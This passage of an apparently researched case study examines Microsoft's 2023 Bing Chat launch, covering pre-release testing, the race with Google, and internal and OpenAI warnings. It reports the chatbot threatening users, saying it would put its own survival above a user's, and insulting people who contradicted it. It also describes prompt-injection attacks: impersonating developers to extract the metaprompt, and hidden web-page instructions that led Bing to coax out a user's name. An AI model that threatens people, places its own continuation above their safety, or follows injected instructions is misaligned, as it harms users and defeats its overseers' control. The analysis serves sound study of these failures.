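That is a hundredth as many sessions, though each takes longer. At 30 turns each, 150 sessions come to 4,500 exchanges, which a team could run automatically with a conversation simulator.

The figure of 150 depends heavily on the assumed 2% failure rate. If only 1 long session in 10,000 went wrong, the tester would need about 30,000 long sessions. The test conversations also have to resemble the ones that cause trouble. A simulated John who asks about football for 30 turns may never trigger a failure, while a person who asks the bot what it secretly wants might trigger one quickly.

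Labelling matters as much as session length. If the labeller recognises only half of the bad sessions, the tester needs about 300 long sessions instead of 150. If the guidelines have no category for the behaviour, no number of sessions is enough. Kevin Scott's claim that such conversations could not be discovered in a laboratory is too strong, at least if failures were anywhere near as common as in this example. To find them, the team would have needed to test long sessions deliberately and decide beforehand that a bot's anger or affection counted as a failure.

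### Warnings that could have shaped the tests

The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* describes a second user on the support forum, who claimed to have had access to the bot from the second week of December 2022 to the first week of January. The bot's replies to this user included "You are stubborn, and I am rational." If the account is accurate, people outside Microsoft were getting hostile replies until about a month before the launch, after the point when Crampton says the company knew how to measure the main problems.

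As with Deepa Gupta, it is unclear which model was answering this user. But both complaints describe a pattern in which the user contradicts or belittles the bot, the bot insists, and the user does not give up. An expert could have turned that pattern into a template in an afternoon, and the simulator could then have run it hundreds of times on the model that Microsoft meant to release. In *The new Bing*, Microsoft says it added tests for problems found in the preview and in later red teaming, but it does not mention adding any for problems found in the Indian trial.

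If The Star's unsourced report of months of tuning is right, someone acted on the complaints, and the team had a tool suited to checking whether the tuning worked. Microsoft has published no measurement of the chatbot's hostility from before the launch.

Crampton, like Bird, defends the limited preview as a way to find new problems. That defence is weaker for a problem that users had already reported on Microsoft's website.

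More time would not necessarily have changed the result. Another month of the same tests would have produced more labelled conversations, but the labels still would not have covered hostility or affection. This is a reason to doubt that haste alone caused the failure, though a team with less to do before a deadline might have gone back to check what its categories left out. Wallach said in the podcast that a company can always delay a product, or decide not to release it, if its safeguards are not good enough. The people making that decision need test results that show when safeguards are inadequate, and a pipeline that did not score the bot for hostility or affection could not produce such results for those behaviors.

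### Testing long conversations since then

Later research suggests the gap was common across the industry. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of evaluations up to December 2023. Fewer than 6% of them considered how people and AI systems interact, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context of use.

Developers have relied heavily on static benchmarks, which are scored tests with a fixed list of questions. These cannot reproduce a quarrel, where each message depends on the reply before it. Weidinger and colleagues see growing interest in tests with several turns, and cite Microsoft's simulation framework as an example, but write that "large gaps remain". They recommend using real conversations to inform the tests that companies run before release. Microsoft could have done this with the transcripts from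 India.

Microsoft's rules have become stricter. According to its 2024 transparency report, product teams must identify, measure and manage the risks of a generative product before deployment, and internal experts give high-impact uses an additional review. Under these rules, a team would catch behavior like Sydney's if it listed the bot's tone and the length of the session among the risks, but it could still comply without considering either.

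A company that has a simulator can run 50-turn conversations as easily as five-turn ones, so a failure within one long session should be easier to catch than it was in 2022. It is unclear whether companies now do this routinely, because the 6% figure describes evaluations from before 2024 and companies may run tests they never publish. As of March 2025, though, researchers in the field did not consider the problem solved.

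Weidinger and colleagues were more worried about people who return to the same chatbot for weeks or months. Such a relationship can change in ways that can't be seen in a single session, and they found too few studies that follow users over time. They compared the problem to a drug's side effects, some of which appear only after many different patients have taken it. Drug regulators collect reports of those effects after approval and use them to change doses and warnings, and Weidinger and colleagues wanted similar monitoring for AI systems.

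## The decision to launch on 7 February

Microsoft decided in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, to put OpenAI's new model into Bing. It saw a chance to challenge Google, which had dominated search for two decades. It chose the launch date of 7 February much later, reportedly to counter an announcement by Google. By the new year, other companies were also racing to challenge Google in search.

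### How Microsoft arrived at the date

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tried the raw model that summer. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and from there into English, and the result convinced him that the model would change search. He told this story to The Verge's editor, Patel, on launch day in *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Nadella then pushed every product team to adopt AI, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (April 2023).

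The Bing team disagreed about how much to change the product. Warren quotes Jordi Ribas, the head of search, as saying that some colleagues wanted to keep the familiar results page and add a chat answer, while others wanted people to search by conversation. Microsoft did both, adding answers to the results page and building a separate chat mode. This choice affected safety, because a user can have a two-hour conversation much more easily in a chat window than through an answer beside a list of links.

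OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice that it would release ChatGPT, as Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Microsoft executives were anxious about the release, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Warren summarises. It meant that their supplier would offer the public a chatbot before they could. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and was an immediate success.

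In Warren's history of Sydney for The Verge, unnamed sources say Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing at an event in late February, but brought it forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Google announced Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft held its event the next day. If the sources are right, Microsoft must have expected Google's announcement, since it could hardly have organised a press event at its headquarters overnight. Warren does not report who changed the date or when. He notes that the finished Bing interface had leaked a few days before the event, which may have been another reason not to wait.

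The sources described a change to an event, and the effect on testing is less clear. The testers lost about two weeks if Microsoft had always meant to open the preview on the day of the event, but less if the engineers had expected to be ready by early February anyway. Two weeks would have been enough to run a few hundred long conversations through Microsoft's simulator, but Microsoft has not indicated that it planned such a test.

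### What Microsoft stood to gain

Google had about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to figures from the analytics firm Statcounter cited in Bove's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023). Even a small shift would be valuable to Microsoft, and its finance executives explained why to investors on the afternoon of the launch, according to the company's transcript, *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Companies had spent more than half a trillion dollars on digital advertising in 2022, about 40% of it on search. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows and search, said each additional point of search-advertising share was therefore a $2 billion revenue opportunity. Microsoft's whole advertising business, including LinkedIn, had brought in nearly $18 billion over the previous year.

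These figures explain why Microsoft wanted to launch, but not why it hurried. Even if it had gained a full percentage point of market share on the first day, launching two weeks early would have brought in about $77 million ($2 billion × 2/52), less than 0.5% of its yearly advertising revenue. Ockenden also told investors to expect the gains gradually. Launching earlier would have been worth much more only if being first brought a lasting advantage.

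Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email seen by The New York Times that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term because it started first. "Sometimes the difference is measured in weeks," he added. He wrote this in March 2023, a month after the launch, so the email is evidence of one executive's view but cannot show why Microsoft chose the date. Google was also an obvious counterexample. Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*, a report from the launch event, points out that several search engines had risen and fallen before Google won, and that Google had benefited from watching their mistakes.

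Nadella described the launch as a race. "The race starts today," he told reporters at the event, and he used the same image with The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern, whom Gruber (2023) quotes. In his best-known remark, from the interview with Patel, he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped Microsoft's innovation would make it come out and show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he said.

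This line is good evidence that Nadella wanted to provoke a public response from Google and judged the launch partly by its effect on a competitor. Critics often quote it as proof of recklessness, but it does not show that he overruled anyone who wanted to wait. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI cared about safety, and he listed safeguards such as the metaprompt and the classifiers.

Microsoft's small market share also meant it had less to lose from taking risks than Google did. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors that a smaller player in a market could keep experimenting and learning with its users. Nadella told Patel that every new user meant extra profit for Microsoft, while Google had to protect all the users and profit it already had. But when Patel asked whether a small share let Microsoft take legal and regulatory risks that Google could not, Nadella said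 he did not look at it that way. Patel was asking about sending readers to publishers' websites, so the answer is weak evidence of how Nadella weighed the risk of a misbehaving chatbot.

In October 2023 Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google. He said Microsoft had added AI to Bing to promote the search engine and give it an edge over Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft CEO testifies artificial intelligence will help Google hold search monopoly* (2023). *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023) reports that he denied AI had led to any dramatic shift in Bing's market share. Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google* quotes him attributing his early comments to the "exuberance of someone who has like 3 percent share". Nadella had a reason to play down his own success, because he was supporting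 a case that Google's position was nearly impossible to attack, but eight months after the launch he could not point to a lasting advantage from having gone first.

### The warnings

The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported that people had warned Microsoft about its chatbot. The Times drew on internal documents and on 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported a warning from OpenAI.

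| Who raised the concern | When | What they feared | Basis of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists and other Microsoft employees, in several documents | About May 2022 | Disinformation flooding Facebook groups, weaker critical thinking, damage to society's shared facts | The New York Times; sources for this point not specified |
| Some of those discussing the chatbot at Microsoft | No date given | A search engine would give users false details | One person with direct knowledge, cited by The New York Times |
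| OpenAI | Early 2023 | Inaccurate and strange replies from a model that needed more training | Unnamed people, cited by The Wall Street Journal |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | After the launch | Users depending on the chatbot, believing its errors or taking it for a human | The New York Times; sources for this point not specified |

The Microsoft documents are probably older than the model that went into Bing. The New York Times dates them to ten months before March 2023, or May 2022, and Microsoft received OpenAI's new model that summer. If the date is right, the employees were writing about language models in general and could not have seen how this one behaved. They also described harms to society at large, disinformation and a weaker ability to think for oneself, which even a chatbot that was always polite could cause.

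These concerns could still have justified caution, but they would not have led a tester to look for the behaviour Bing Chat showed in February 2023. The newspaper's description of the documents does not mention a bot threatening its users or professing love for them.

A more specific objection to putting a chatbot in a search engine was that people use search engines to find facts, and chatbots sometimes invent answers. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The New York Times that the company had made the bot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. That was a reasonable response, although search results reduce invented answers without eliminating them.

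OpenAI's warning most closely matched what happened. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dates it to early 2023, at most a few weeks before the launch. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, reproduces the Journal's report that OpenAI warned of the dangers of rushing to use its technology "without training it more" and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. Warren adds that reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time.

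More training probably meant showing the model more examples of good and bad replies, or having people rate its answers. Such training affects how a chatbot behaves in every conversation, while the filters Microsoft also relied on can only block a bad reply after the model has written it.

How much OpenAI foresaw depends on what it meant by "strange" replies. The word could cover declarations of love, but also nonsense or sudden changes of subject. Neowin writes that OpenAI had warned of "these kinds of interactions", referring to the odd and personal replies that users later received, which is a stronger claim than the wording HKCERT reproduces. These outlets were all summarising the same Journal article, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The Journal's sources also spoke after the February conversations had become famous, and could easily have remembered a general warning as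 a precise one.

OpenAI would have benefited commercially if Microsoft had moved more slowly, because ChatGPT competed with Bing Chat. It also stood to benefit in June 2023 from a story that it had urged caution. On launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on stage with Nadella and said that the new Bing "looks fantastic" (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*). His remark does not refute the Journal's account, because people often support a partner in public after disagreeing in private.

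The warning is also consistent with OpenAI's own release timing. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until 14 March, five weeks after Microsoft released an early version to the public.

Most people who worried about the launch in advance expected the bot to get facts wrong. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told O'Brien that newer technology would mitigate the problems that had ruined Tay, and that the risk to Microsoft's reputation was now inaccurate answers. But Google's reviewers had considered harm from a chatbot's personality. Their concerns before Google released Bard included injury to users who become emotionally attached to a chatbot.

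### The Ethics and Society team

Microsoft also had fewer ethicists working together by the time it launched Bing Chat. Its Ethics and Society team helped product groups apply the company's AI principles and wrote rules where there were none. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (March 2023) reports that the team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A former employee described colleagues reading the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not knowing how to apply them. The team had also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people.

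In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people, mostly by moving members to other groups. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting whose audio Platformer obtained. He said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concern about harm to society. Montgomery said he probably would not, since "the pressures remain the same", but he assured the team that it was evolving and would not disappear.

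The recording is some of the best evidence of pressure inside Microsoft, because it captures an executive speaking before anyone had a launch to defend or criticise. It also predates ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success cannot have started the pressure, although it may have increased it.

The team's work on another product gives some idea of how much influence its warnings had. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where users could buy the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in several test countries.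 Microsoft said that it had modified the tool in response to the memo. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft could have made other changes, but in both the product group was free to decline the team's advice.

The New York Times reports that the remaining members joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and that Montgomery told them in a December email that their work was still vital. They therefore had regular opportunities to raise objections before the launch, but what they said in those meetings is not public. The concerns about Bing that the newspaper says they documented date from after the launch. One was that people might mistake a chatbot that used "I" and emojis for a human being, which was closer to the problem with Sydney than anything in the 2022 documents.

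Members of the small team told Platformer that they had too few people to carry out their plans. Three people involved in the ethics work on the chatbot told The New York Times that the experts could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton replied that experts across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the training data. Both accounts can be true if the ethicists who asked were not among those key people.

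On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees across the company. Because this happened a month after the launch, it cannot have weakened the pre-release review, though the October reorganisation could have.

Crampton explained Microsoft's reasoning in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), a company blog post of 1 May. A single team responsible for ethical AI "was not going to meet our objectives", she wrote, so the company had spread the work across its business groups, as it already did for privacy, security and accessibility. Nearly 350 people now worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Microsoft had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to models such as GPT-4. It had also moved former members of Ethics and Society into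 user research and design teams, and the final cut affected seven people.

There is a good case for this arrangement. A specialist inside a product team sees a design early, while it is still easy to change, and a central team of 30 could not have followed every product at a company as large as Microsoft. But the specialist works for people who want to ship the product, and may find it harder to argue for delay than someone who reports elsewhere. Crampton does not say in the post whether any of the transferred staff went to Bing.

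Crampton's explanation also differs from the one Montgomery gave in October. Both said the work was moving into product teams, but Montgomery cited pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly, while Crampton presented the move as a lesson from experience about what works. Microsoft may have had both reasons. Ethics and Society trained and advised product leaders, and no published rule let it stop a release. When Microsoft reduced the team, it lost people who might have argued for more testing, but it did not remove a formal barrier to the launch.

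### The limits on the preview

Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, said at the event that the new Bing would start as a limited preview on desktop computers, O'Brien reports. Calling it a preview signalled to users that the product was unfinished. People had to join a waitlist for the full version, while everyone else could try a small number of queries. Platformer adds that Microsoft planned to limit how many queries each user could run, at least at first, but did not specify the number.

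The waiting list and query limits were real precautions, though Google was more cautious and initially gave Bard only to trusted testers. The waiting list restricted how many people could run into a fault at the same time, but did little to control how each of them used the bot. The query limits still allowed conversations long enough to change the bot's tone. A cap of a few exchanges per session would have been a more direct precaution, but Microsoft would have needed to know that long sessions were dangerous.

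Microsoft also planned to expand the preview quickly. On launch day, before the company had seen how the first users fared, Hood told investors that it would roll Bing out "to millions over the coming weeks". Microsoft could still abandon this plan if the results were bad, but doing so would disappoint investors as well as users.

Nadella treated public use as part of developing the product. He said at the event that AI had to reflect human preferences and social norms, and "you're not going to do that in a lab". But what Microsoft could learn from the public depended on what it had already ruled out by testing. A longer trial with a few thousand volunteers would also have taken place outside the lab.

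### The errors in the demonstration

Microsoft's presentation contained factual mistakes. On stage, an executive used Bing to plan a five-day trip to Mexico City, compare televisions and make a quiz about 1990s music, and the answers appeared almost instantly. In another demonstration, the version of the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap.

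Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, checked the answers the following week. He found that Bing had put Gap's operating margin (the share of sales left as profit after operating costs) at 5.9%. The figure in Gap's report was 4.6%, and 5.9% did not appear anywhere in it. Microsoft responded that it expected the system to make mistakes during the preview.

This error shows that linking a model to reliable text, Microsoft's main answer to employees who worried about false details, did not always prevent them. The chatbot had access to the correct figure and still produced a wrong one. Microsoft's early evaluations also found that unsupported statements were more common on certain subjects, including company earnings, although the company has not said whether it knew this before the launch. Anyone preparing the event could have checked the summary against Gap's report in a few minutes.

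A promotional video for Google's Bard also included a factual error that week. Google's parent company lost more than $100 billion in market value, according to Bove. Bing's errors came to light later and attracted less attention at first, so for several days Microsoft appeared to have had the better launch.

### Who approved the launch

Patel asked Nadella how Microsoft had known the product was ready, and whether a committee had decided. Nadella answered with the story about translating Rumi. He did not mention a review or name anyone who had approved the release. When Patel later asked who had decided to keep the name Bing, Nadella confirmed that he had. The interview was short, and he may have told the Rumi story because it was more interesting.

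No approval, objection or condition from Microsoft's reviewers is public. The Responsible AI Standard required the team to review its Impact Assessment before each new release stage, so the reviewers should have considered it shortly before the preview opened. It is unknown whether they did, what they decided, or whether anyone consulted them again when the date moved. The waiting list might have been a condition they set or, equally, a way to manage computing costs, since Ockenden told investors that the new Bing cost more to run than ordinary search.

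The Bing team did not necessarily take every step the Standard required. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible AI rules. They were speaking about the company in general, so their account may not apply to Bing. Crampton answered that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

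It is also unclear whether OpenAI took its warning to the Deployment Safety Board, where its staff could have objected to the release. If they objected there, Microsoft launched despite a formal objection from its partner. If the board had already approved the model, some people at OpenAI apparently still thought it was not ready. The board's review of capabilities may also not have covered a warning about strange replies.

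## The leaked instructions

On 8 February 2023, the day after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a Stanford computer science student named Kevin Liu used prompt injection to make the bot print its metaprompt, or standing instructions. According to WebJosh's *Bing chatbot says it feels 'violated and exposed' after attack*, Liu got the bot to respond as if he were one of its programmers, and was surprised to see the name Sydney in the reply. The next day Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained the instructions by claiming to work at OpenAI, and posted them on Twitter.

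Several people using different approaches got essentially the same text. This was stronger evidence than a single screenshot, because a language model can invent a convincing set of rules but was unlikely to have invented the same ones each time. On 14 February, Microsoft's Caitlin Roulston confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. The technology site BGR quotes her as calling them "part of an evolving list of controls", so the leaked text was one version of rules that Microsoft was still changing.

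### What Microsoft told the bot

Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced von Hagen's copy, which has about 40 rules. They fall into five main kinds:

| Kind of rule | What Microsoft asked for |
|---|---|
| Identity | Present itself as Bing Search and keep the name Sydney private |
| Style | Be positive and engaging, avoid controversy, suggest what the user might type next |
| Search | Look things up whenever that could help, cite the results, add no facts of its own |
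| Harmful requests | Offer a harmless alternative, refuse jokes that could hurt a group, respect copyright |
| Confidentiality | Refuse to reveal or change the rules |

Microsoft wanted to keep the name Sydney hidden, but it undermined its own identity rules by using the name in nearly every line of the instructions, which the model read before each reply. The search rules did not guarantee accurate answers either, as the bot's mistake about Gap at the launch event had shown.

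The rules on harmful requests show that the team was worried about what users might ask for. They cover physical, emotional and financial harm, and users who invent a pretext, such as a test or acting, to get harmful content. No rule covers what the bot should do when a user insults it, contradicts it for ten minutes or asks about its feelings, and Microsoft's tests before launch didn't cover these situations either.

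Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written rules instead of the kind of training OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. In that training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The leaked text is weak evidence for his theory, because a company can use both methods, and BGR notes that users had found similar rules behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's reported warning that the model needed more training is better evidence that something was missing from its training.

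### Why written rules could not guarantee behaviour

At each step of a reply, Bing Chat's model estimated the next word roughly as follows:

P(next word | metaprompt, search results, earlier turns, user's message, reply so far)

The model receives the metaprompt and the user's messages as one stream of text. The metaprompt makes a reply that follows its instructions more likely, but a user's message can make a different reply more likely still. Bing Chat's confidentiality rule and a user's claim to be a developer were both just text for the model to take into account, unlike a password that ordinary software can check before it opens a file.

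The data scientist Riley Goodside had shown the problem in September 2022 with GPT-3. He asked it to translate a passage that contained an order to ignore the request and write something else, and GPT-3 followed the order. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack and went through the possible defences. Goodside had already tried warning the model that the passage might contain tricks, but it still followed the order. Putting the passage inside quotation marks looked promising until someone found a way around it. A second model could check for attacks, but it would also have to read the attacker's text and could be fooled in the same way.

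Databases once had a similar weakness, in which someone could type a command into a form that asked for a name. Programmers solved it by sending the program's own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats that text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

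To keep the instructions secret, the confidentiality rule also had to hold against every attempt to extract them. If it held 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) and users made 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that it held every time would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Thousands of people had tried the new Bing within about a week, Roulston told The Washington Post, in *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, and many of them enjoyed testing its limits.

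Microsoft also had filters that could remove a reply. Tom's Hardware described provocative messages vanishing before the bot had finished writing them. A filter could also have compared each reply with the metaprompt and blocked close copies, though a user could have evaded this check by asking for a paraphrase or a translation. The leaks show that no filter reliably stopped even a nearly complete copy.

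### The replies to von Hagen

Five days after publishing the rules, von Hagen asked the bot what it knew and thought about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, the bot correctly listed personal details he had made public, then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him.

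He also published other exchanges. In one, the bot accused him and Liu of hacking it and warned of "legal consequences", according to Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user*. Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* reports another, in which the bot said it would probably choose its own survival over his.

The most famous exchange, which Willison reproduces, includes the lines "My rules are more important than not harming you" and "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Von Hagen had asked the bot which mattered more, protecting its rules from him or not harming him, so the idea of a conflict came from his question. Much of the rest came from the metaprompt. The bot called its rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase from the confidentiality rule, and listed the harmless alternatives it was supposed to offer when someone requested harmful content.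 It had apparently turned Microsoft's safety rules about harmful requests into a threatening statement of when it might harm a person.

The bot could not carry out any of this. It could search the web and write text, and the rules confined its actions to the chat. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel at risk, though he worried about what a more capable system could do.

Bing Chat could refer to the leak because it had searched the web before answering. Willison's copy of the exchange shows searches for von Hagen's name and for "Bing Chat." The results included his posts about the rules, and the system passed them to the model along with his question. The model's training data ended in 2021, so without live search it could not have identified him or described what he did in February 2023.

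This created a feedback loop. A user published an odd conversation, reporters wrote about it, Bing's search engine found the articles, and the bot read about its own behaviour while composing new replies. The articles did not permanently change the model, but any later conversation could retrieve them. When Tom's Hardware asked the bot who had harmed it, it began an answer about Liu and von Hagen. According to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), it complained to Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien about news coverage of its mistakes, then insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. When someone gave it a link to Willison's article about its behaviour, it dismissed the article as fiction.

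Articles about the bot did not always make it hostile. When Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, also asked about von Hagen, the bot found the same posts but said they didn't bother it and called him friendly and intelligent. It may have responded differently because Thompson had not opened by asking it to choose between its rules and a person's safety, or because Microsoft had updated it in the meantime. Thompson found that a web search usually interrupted the Sydney personality, apparently because the latest answer had the most influence on the next one and a page of search results read like ordinary Bing. Live search could therefore calm the bot as well as provoke it, and a few tests that showed only one of these effects would have been misleading.

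### Instructions hidden in web pages

Liu and von Hagen attacked the bot in their own conversations, so the replies affected only them. Later in February, a group of German security researchers described a more serious version, which they called indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). An attacker writes instructions into a web page or an email, and they take effect when a chatbot reads it for an innocent user.

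The researchers first built their own test applications, which gave OpenAI models mock versions of tools such as search, email and an address book. They then tested Bing Chat through the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions in parts of the page that a reader would not see. The pages were files on the researchers' own computers, so the tests did not expose any real users.

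In one test, hidden text instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. The bot answered, asked about his plans and his work, and then asked whether he wrote under a pen name. When he gave a name, the bot urged him to follow a link containing a code based on that name, which could have passed the name to an attacker. The instructions had specified the goal but not how to achieve it. In other tests, the bot gave false summaries, avoided a particular newspaper as a source and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

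Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but followed them when they came from a web page. In most cases the hidden instructions kept working for the rest of the session. Microsoft's description of its classifiers does not mention checking web pages for hidden instructions.

The researchers showed that the attacks could work, often on the first try, but they did not measure the success rate or test whether Bing's search engine would retrieve a hostile page from the public web. Their results therefore do not show how likely an ordinary user was to encounter an attack. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft.

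Prompt injection has remained a problem since Bing Chat. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the company had given few details of its defences. OpenAI's head of information security then addressed the risk publicly. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (May 2026) examines how injected text can make chatbots leak private data. It cites work on EchoLeak, which its discoverers describe as the first "zero-click" attack of this kind on a product in use, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. The possible damage has grown as companies connect models to more tools. Bing Chat could be manipulated into misleading its user, and an assistant with access to email can also be manipulated into sending messages.

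### What the review could have known

The leak of the metaprompt was predictable. By the launch, people had known for almost five months that users could override a model's instructions and make it print them. In September 2022, Twitter users did both to a recruitment company's bot and also got it to post a threat. The blogger Shawn Wang had also exposed the hidden prompts of Notion AI, a writing assistant (The Decoder, *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*). It was also publicly known that no dependable fix existed. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he wanted to be confident he could secure such software before releasing it.

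The rule against revealing the instructions shows that somebody at Microsoft expected users to ask for them. The team may have accepted that the text would leak, which would have been reasonable, since the rules contained little that could help a competitor or endanger a user. But in that case it made little sense to tell the bot that the rules were secret, which gave it something to defend when users asked about them.

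Indirect injection was harder to foresee. Greshake and colleagues presented it as a form of attack that had not been investigated, so Microsoft could not have found it on a list of known problems. But they built their test applications before Bing Chat came out, guessing what future products would look like, while Microsoft knew what its own product would look like. Its security staff could have reached the same idea by asking what would happen if a web page, which anyone can write, contained instructions for the chatbot.

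The feedback from news coverage was the newest of these problems. ChatGPT could not read that morning's articles about itself, and before the launch there was no such coverage of Bing for testers to find. They could have given the bot a few mock articles about a misbehaving Bing, but they would have had to suspect that its reputation could affect its replies.

Competition with Google explains little about the leak. Nobody had a defence against such leaks, two more weeks of testing would not have produced one, and waiting for one would have meant not launching at all. The pressure to launch could have mattered more for indirect injection. Checking the text of web pages with the existing classifiers was ordinary engineering work that a team with more time might have done, though it would have stopped only some attacks.

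## The long conversations of February 2023

From 13 February, users of the preview published conversations in which Bing Chat scolded them, lamented its existence or declared its love. An argument about what year it was and a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, became especially well known. Microsoft blamed long sessions, but several of the published conversations went wrong after only a few messages.

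### The argument about the year

On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar* was showing. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the user was looking for a showing in the English town of Blackpool. The bot assumed this meant the 2009 film, and the user explained that they wanted the sequel, which had been in cinemas for two months. The bot replied that the sequel would come out on 16 December 2022. It treated this as a future date even though it gave the current date as 12 February 2023.

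When the user questioned this, the bot agreed that 2022 could not be in the future if the year was 2023. It then resolved the contradiction by saying the year was 2022, and apologised for misstating the date. This probably happened because its training data ended in 2021, so nearly everything it had learned about the film described it as forthcoming.

From then on, the model's input for every reply included its own claim about the year, and defending the claim was a more natural continuation than dropping it. The user said their phone showed 2023, and the bot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. The user asked it to trust them, and it accused them of wasting its time. When they asked why it sounded aggressive, it said it was being assertive and called them stubborn. Later it told them, "You have not been a good user."

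The bot ended by offering three choices: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation with a better attitude. Willison noticed that the first two also appeared as buttons. These were suggested replies for the user, and Microsoft's metaprompt included an instruction to generate them.

In the published excerpts, the user contradicted the bot, offered to give it reasons, said they meant well and finally asked how they could help it believe them, but wrote nothing hostile. Willison considered whether the screenshots were a prank, but thought they were genuine because they resembled other people's conversations and the account's history looked legitimate. When Fortune showed Microsoft the bot's replies, the company did not dispute them. Its spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

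### Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation

Roose talked to the bot on the evening of 14 February, and The New York Times published the transcript two days later. In the accompanying column, he wrote that he had pushed the bot to test its limits. He therefore prompted some, but not all, of what made the conversation famous.

| Stage | What Roose asked for | What the bot introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Opening questions | Its name, its rules, its wishes and what caused it stress | A story about other users requesting offensive jokes |
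| The shadow self | A description of its hidden dark side | The particular wishes, such as being free and alive |
| Forbidden acts | Hypothetical acts that would satisfy this dark side, then its "ultimate fantasy" | The particular acts, such as making a deadly virus |
| Declarations of love | Nothing romantic, though he had said that he liked and trusted it | The love, and the claims about his marriage |

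The opening questions were friendly and concerned the bot itself rather than anything a person would look up. Roose asked early on whether its internal code name was Sydney. Fortune (2023) reports that after a discussion of whether the bot would like to see images, the bot said that it was not stressed but that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry". It added that people had asked it for jokes about religion, ethnicity and disability, and that it had refused.

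The bot probably made up its memory of other people's requests. The model received only the current session, so it had no record of them. Its metaprompt contained a rule about declining jokes that could hurt a group, and the bot may have based the memory on that rule.

Roose then explained the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that a person hides, and asked the bot to describe its own. The bot answered hypothetically at first, saying that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and of the Bing team's control, and would want to be free, powerful and alive. These lines were a response to Roose's request for a dark side, and they are more alarming without that context.

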